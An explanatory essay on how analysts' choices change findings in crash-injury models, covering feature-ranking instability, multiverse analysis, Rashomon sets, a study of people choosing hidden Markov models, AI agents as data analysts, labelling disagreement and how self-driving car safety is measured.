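Another version of the pedestrian analysis, in Cummings's slides, uses the same number of crashes and deaths but 18 features instead of 16. The two extra features are the day of the week and the crash's relation to a junction. Neither ranks higher than eighth by any network method, so leaving them out should not have mattered much.

The feature rankings nevertheless differed a lot between the slides and the report. On leave-one-out, speed limit falls from second in the slides to twelfth in the report, while the pedestrian's motion rises from sixth to first and month from thirteenth to third. Across the 16 shared features, the rank correlation between the two leave-one-out lists is only 0.33. An agency reading the slides would see speed limit in the top two on all five methods, but in the report it falls outside the top five on three of them.

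The two extra features may not be the only cause. Average network accuracy was about 80% in the report but 67% in the slides, a large gap for such a small change in the inputs. The accuracies for the driver models also differ between the two documents, so Cummings and Li may have changed other settings. With so few deaths, retraining the networks could by itself have reordered the list. Whatever the cause, Cummings and Li analyzed what appear to be the same 310 crashes twice and got different results on whether speed limits matter much.

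### Reporting many analyses

Multiverse analysis, which runs every sensible combination of choices, would make comparisons like this systematic. For the pedestrian data, an analyst could cross the two feature sets with several data splits, two kinds of model and a few ways of handling the rarity of deaths. Reporting a quantity with a fixed meaning would be better than reporting a rank. For example, if a speed limit 10 km/h higher multiplied the predicted odds of death by between 1.8 and 2.9 in nearly every version, an agency could act on that range without having to choose one model.

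According to *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, analysts usually present such results as a histogram or a specification curve, which orders the estimates from lowest to highest. To find out which decisions cause the spread, some fit a second model that predicts each result from the decisions behind it, then check that model's feature importance scores. The paper warns that these scores can be wrong if the second model fits badly, so the original problem can recur in the second model.

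Even competent analysts can reach widely different conclusions from the same data. Bertran and colleagues describe a study in which 29 human teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In their own experiment, Bertran and colleagues told some AI analysts that a hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to hunt for support. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

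They also found that a detailed description of the method can narrow the spread of estimates. When they gave AI analysts the documented choices of one team from the referee study, their estimates clustered around that team's result. This is only one example, but it suggests that crash modellers could settle some disagreements by writing down more of what they did.

A multiverse still depends on which analyses someone chooses to include. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that researchers could use AI to generate many results and report the ones they like. A list of choices drawn up in advance will also miss some. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from the AI analyses by Bertran and colleagues fell outside the fixed list used to classify them.

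### Importance across all good models

Fisher and colleagues take a different approach and ask how much any accurate model could rely on a feature. They start with a single model and scramble one feature, for example by giving each driver another driver's sobriety. Model reliance is the ratio of the prediction error after scrambling to the error before:

MR = error with the feature scrambled / error with the original data

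A reliance of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a reliance of 2 means its error doubles. They consider every model of a chosen type whose error is within a fixed margin of a reference model's. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. The range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set is called model class reliance.

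They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, using records from 3,373 people in Broward County, Florida. They could not inspect COMPAS itself, so they studied models that predicted its scores about equally well. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges don't overlap, so the second group matters more whichever of these models an analyst picks. A similar result for sobriety and left shoulder width would be much stronger evidence than five rankings.

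Recent studies show how unrepresentative a single model can be. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared feature rankings from the best decision tree with those from at least 10,000 near-best trees. On seven of the datasets, Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, ranged from −0.22 to 0.71. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised it to between 0.59 and 0.93, so an analyst may not need thousands of models to get a fairly stable ranking.

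Similar accuracy does not guarantee similar explanations in driving research either. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) measured agreement among comparably accurate models of traffic scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for another. Correlated features are one reason good models can differ. In a simulation with 1,000 near-optimal logistic regressions, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) found two correlated features that were almost interchangeable. Any single model might have used one and made the other look irrelevant.

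The analyst still has to choose the type of model, the reference model and the margin of error, which Fisher and colleagues set at about 10%. A wider margin admits more models and can only widen the range. Fisher and colleagues also had no way to compute the range for neural networks.

The range also does not cover features missing from the models, such as seat-belt use in the driver analysis. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the approach to unobserved confounding, where a missing variable affects both a feature and the outcome.

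## Whether the finding extends to model selection, labelling and self-driving cars

Cummings and Li made almost all the choices in their study themselves, so the study doesn't show how often modellers would make different choices. Chen and Cummings tested this for one choice. They gave 33 people the same information about the same candidate models and asked each person to pick the best one.

### Thirty-three people choose a model

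The candidates were hidden Markov models, which represent a sequence of observations as depending on an unseen state that changes over time. The state affects how likely each observation is. For example, a player of the strategy game StarCraft II might switch between a building state and an attacking state. The modeller has to set the number of states before training and has no target variable to check that choice against.

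Chen and Cummings trained models with 2 to 20 states on 30, 490 and 2,980 recorded games. They compared the models using seven information criteria, formulas that reward a close fit and penalise complexity:

criterion = −2 log L + penalty

AIC and BIC both score a model as −2 ln L plus a penalty for each parameter, where L is the probability of the data under the model, and the model with the lowest score is chosen. The penalty per parameter is 2 points in AIC and the logarithm of the size of the dataset in BIC. On the smallest dataset, going from two states to nine adds 203 parameters and lowers the first term by 856 points. The AIC penalty rises by only 406 points, so the nine-state model has the lower score. The BIC penalty is about 8.5 points per parameter and rises by 1,733 in total, so the two-state model has the lower score.

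The participants also saw three measures from cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. These were the best average fit, the most consistent fit and the best worst case.

| Games | AIC's choice | BIC's choice | Cross-validation | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 states | 2 states | Three different models | Mostly split between 2 and 6 states |
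| 490 | 19 states | 7 states | Two of three measures favour 7 | 31 of 33 chose 7 |
| 2,980 | 20 states | 14 states | Three different models | Scattered |

The near-unanimous choice is weaker evidence for seven states than it looks, because the two measures that agreed were not independent. A model whose fit varies little will also tend to have a good worst case.

Where the measures conflicted, participants gave opposite reasons. Thirteen chose a two-state model for the smallest dataset, and one of them said they often preferred simplicity to accuracy. Another participant avoided that model because "explaining everything with just two variables sounds dangerous". One person trusted consistency more in large datasets, and another in small ones.

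Many participants also changed their own priorities between scenarios. In each scenario they rated the importance of the information criteria and the three cross-validation measures from 1 to 5. Chen and Cummings compared the ratings in pairs and gave points whenever the order changed between scenarios, up to 12. The average score was 3.7, and they classed the thirteen people who scored 5 or more as inconsistent. Random ratings would give an average of about 6.3.

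That label may be harsh. In Chen and Cummings's worked example, two one-point changes in the ratings are enough to produce a score of 4. Changing priorities between a dataset of 30 games and one of 2,980 can also be sensible, since published guidance favours criteria like AIC for small datasets and BIC for large ones. But only two of the thirteen gave dataset size as their reason.

Chen and Cummings found no link between consistency and experience (p = 0.34), but only ten participants had more than three years' experience, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Twenty-seven of the 33 participants were students, and nobody knew what the data were or what the model was for. Ten said they wanted to know more about the context. People who knew the purpose might have agreed more. But the participants chose from a short list prepared for them, and modellers who start from raw data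 have many more ways to differ.

### AI agents as analysts

Chen and Cummings also gave the scenarios to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Google Bard, three times each. Every chatbot gave different answers to the same prompt in at least one scenario. Those chatbots are long obsolete, but newer AI agents that carry out whole analyses disagree too.

Part of the disagreement between AI agents depends on which model they run on. Gao and Xiao used two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for their 150 stock-market analyses. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation and all of the Opus agents used variance ratios, both accepted measures. Trading volume grew by 6.1% a year when measured in dollars but fell by 4.6% when measured in shares.

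Agents can also agree without copying one another if they share a habit. When Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 of them measured volume by counting shares. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points instead of 10.7. All 150 of the original agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had calculated relative changes. The wording of the instructions may explain some of that gap.

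Studies differ on how much the user's instructions matter. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, most of the effect came from telling agents to look for supporting results. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly. The AI auditor rejected over half of the analyses by agents told to look for support, compared with about 22% of the others. Miao and colleagues found a stronger effect from personas with opposing prior beliefs, in fields ranging from political science to biology. The size of the effect probably depends on how strongly the prompt expresses the belief and how much freedom the task allows.

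Agents can also check other people's choices cheaply. In a second exercise, Gao and Xiao had one agent list the alternatives to each decision in a published study, a second reject the indefensible ones before seeing any results, and a third run some of the rest. They did this for ten studies from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. The alternative analyses usually found an effect in the same direction as the published one, but it was often not statistically significant. In two studies, none of the alternative analyses supported the published conclusion. Gao and Xiao did not choose all ten studies at random, so the failure rate may not be typical. A road agency could easily afford the same check on a crash model.

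### Labelling errors and reasonable disagreement

Cummings and Li used the injury labels police had recorded and did not have anyone relabel the crashes, so their study provides no evidence about how labellers' judgments affect a model. Other research does, but it covers two different problems. A labelling error is a label that conflicts with a fact or a clear definition, such as recording a fatal crash as minor. A reasonable disagreement occurs when the definition leaves room for judgment, as when two people differ on whether a street feels safe.

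Adding labellers helps correct errors. If each person independently mislabels 10% of items, a majority vote of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But when people disagree about the right label, adding labellers makes the majority label more stable while leaving the disagreement out of the data. If 60% of people consider a street safe and 40% do not, a majority of three labellers will call it safe about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

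Researchers have often reported too little to tell which problem they had. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, examined 200 machine-learning papers from 2013 to 2018. In 45 of them, the researchers appeared to have had people create new labels. In 19 of those 45, they did not say who the labellers were. In only six did they report having several people label each item, and in three of those six they gave a measure of how well the labellers agreed.

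Labellers can tell errors from differences of opinion by discussing their disagreements, as Geiger and colleagues did when they had to label the papers themselves. On average, their first answers to a question were unanimous for only 48% of papers. When they discussed the differences, they usually found that someone had missed a piece of information, so most of their disagreement was error.

Labelling errors can do a lot of damage when one outcome is rare. Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, cites research that found an average error rate of 3.4% in ten widely used datasets. The rate in crash records may be higher or lower, but even a lower rate would matter. If all 23,949 severe crashes in the driver dataset were labelled correctly and police had wrongly recorded 1% of the others as severe, about 27% of the crashes labelled severe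 would be mislabelled.

Recent work has paid more attention to reasonable disagreement. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and argue that researchers often treat differences in perspective as noise. They cite findings that labellers are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and that men rating street safety miss risks that women experience. They also warn that people checking machine-suggested labels tend to accept plausible ones, which makes the labels look more settled than they are.

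This argument is convincing for hate speech and perceived safety, but it applies less to crash injuries, because medical records can often show how serious they were. Self-driving cars need some labels that are usually matters of fact, such as whether an object in a photograph is a pedestrian, and others that can require judgment, such as whether the pedestrian is about to cross. When a label requires judgment, Munir and colleagues would keep the range of views instead of looking for a single right answer.

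### Human decisions as safety hazards

Cummings has since argued that the people who design, maintain and test AI systems can create hazards just as operators can. A slide in *Deploying AI*, Cummings's talk on lessons from self-driving cars, reads, "Human errors in operation get replaced with human errors in coding".

In the 2023 paper, Cummings cites the article for the claim that people introduce bias when they curate data, design algorithms and interpret results, then extends the argument to safety. Users and outside inspectors may not know the assumptions behind a system, so they can't judge how far to trust it. Her main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its designers had decided not to alert the safety driver when the vision system struggled to identify a possible threat, and the car could not detect that the driver was distracted. Cummings says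 these two decisions led directly to the death.

Cummings made a related point about maintenance at a June 2024 workshop, without citing the article. She said that developers have to keep updating AI systems and cleaning new data, and that a system built for one setting may fail in another. Her example was Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded in San Francisco without training its cars enough on articulated buses. The National Academies summarised the workshop in *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Cummings also published a paper on the subject in *IEEE Access*, *Identifying AI Hazards and Responsibility Gaps* (2025).

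In a September 2026 interview with Duncombe for *Physics Today*, Cummings did not mention the article either. She drew on her experience in aviation instead, recalling that about one person a month died during the three years she flew F-18s. She attributed the deaths to problems between pilots and their computers. She also described neural networks as unpredictable by design. This differs from practitioner-induced bias, because a network can behave unpredictably even if every modeller would have built it the same way.

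### From disagreement to danger on the road

The conflicting crash rankings do not show that self-driving cars are dangerous. Cummings and Li were trying to explain injuries, whereas a car's vision system has to detect a pedestrian in time, which it can do even if people disagree about which inputs matter most. Agreement would not make the car safe either, since a whole team of engineers could overlook articulated buses.

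Other choices in the crash study have close equivalents in a self-driving car. For example, engineers must choose a decision threshold, which is how confident the system should be before it brakes. The car may hit someone if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, the car will brake for shadows and other drivers may run into it.

A regulator can test the result of all these choices together by counting crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared its cars' injury crashes with those of human drivers in 2026. Outcomes like these are better evidence of safety than agreement among modellers, but the comparison involves choices of its own. Suppose a driverless fleet has 40 injury crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.8 per million:

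| Human drivers used for comparison | Injury crashes per million miles | Fleet's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers on all roads in the state | 1.0 | 20% |
| All drivers on the same city streets | 2.0 | 60% |
| Sober drivers in newer cars on the same streets | 1.2 | 33% |

These numbers are invented, but each baseline is reasonable for some purpose. The second suits a city deciding whether to let the fleet replace ordinary traffic, and the third suits someone choosing between taking a driverless taxi and driving home sober.

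The definition of a crash also affects the comparison. If police are not told about a third of human drivers' injury crashes, the true human rate is one and a half times the recorded one. Counting only serious injuries reduces that problem but leaves few crashes to compare. If the self-driving fleet had two serious crashes where human drivers would have had three, its true rate could plausibly be from a twelfth of the human rate to more than double it.

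The comparison still has some value, because the fleet has fewer injury crashes than each of the three groups of human drivers. The choice of baseline affects how large the fleet's advantage is, but not whether it has one. If a company published its results under every reasonable baseline, readers could check whether the same was true of its cars.

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings disputes the general claim that driverless cars will be safer than human drivers. She told Duncombe that no car is truly self-driving, because remote operators supervise all of them. If so, a good crash record depends on both the cars and their operators, and it might not last if a company cut its operators. A count of injury crashes would also not include failures like the one she noted in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars stopped during a power outage and caused gridlock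 while they waited for remote operators.

Crash records also describe past driving. Cummings points out that companies constantly update their software and that small changes can have unexpected effects. Millions of safe miles are therefore weaker evidence about next month's version, or about a city with different buses.

Cummings also tests outcomes. She told Duncombe that her team drove cars in hands-free mode towards an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour a couple of hundred times, and found that one driver-assist system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. Such tests can reveal a serious fault before anyone is hurt, but they are less useful for proving that a system is safe. Even with no failures in 200 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%.

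### Documenting the choices

Cummings and her colleagues mainly recommend better records. Chen and Cummings want modellers to report how much they value simplicity over accuracy and to justify any departure from published guidance. If the best model varies greatly with the measure used, they suggest asking whether that type of model suits the data. Cummings also wants regular audits of data and models in safety-critical systems. When the analyst is an AI, Bertran and colleagues would also report the exact prompts, because readers cannot otherwise tell whether someone told the agent to look for a particular answer.

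Records like these would make many of the problems in the crash study easier to find. For instance, if Cummings and Li had said which cases they used to score each pedestrian model, readers would not have to work it out from the percentages. The most useful record for labels is probably each person's original answer, because nobody can recover a disagreement from the majority vote alone.

But a complete record of one analysis does not show what results another would have produced. Gao and Xiao reproduced the main estimates of all ten studies they checked, yet some of the conclusions depended heavily on choices that the published papers did not discuss. Five of the papers contained claims of robustness that their own data did not support.

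A standard form would also miss some choices, and *ForkSCOPE* cites a case in which an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. Modellers can only document the choices they notice, and they may not know why they made those decisions. Chen and Cummings classed thirteen people as inconsistent, and eleven of them did not explain why their priorities had changed, even though the survey asked for their reasoning each time.
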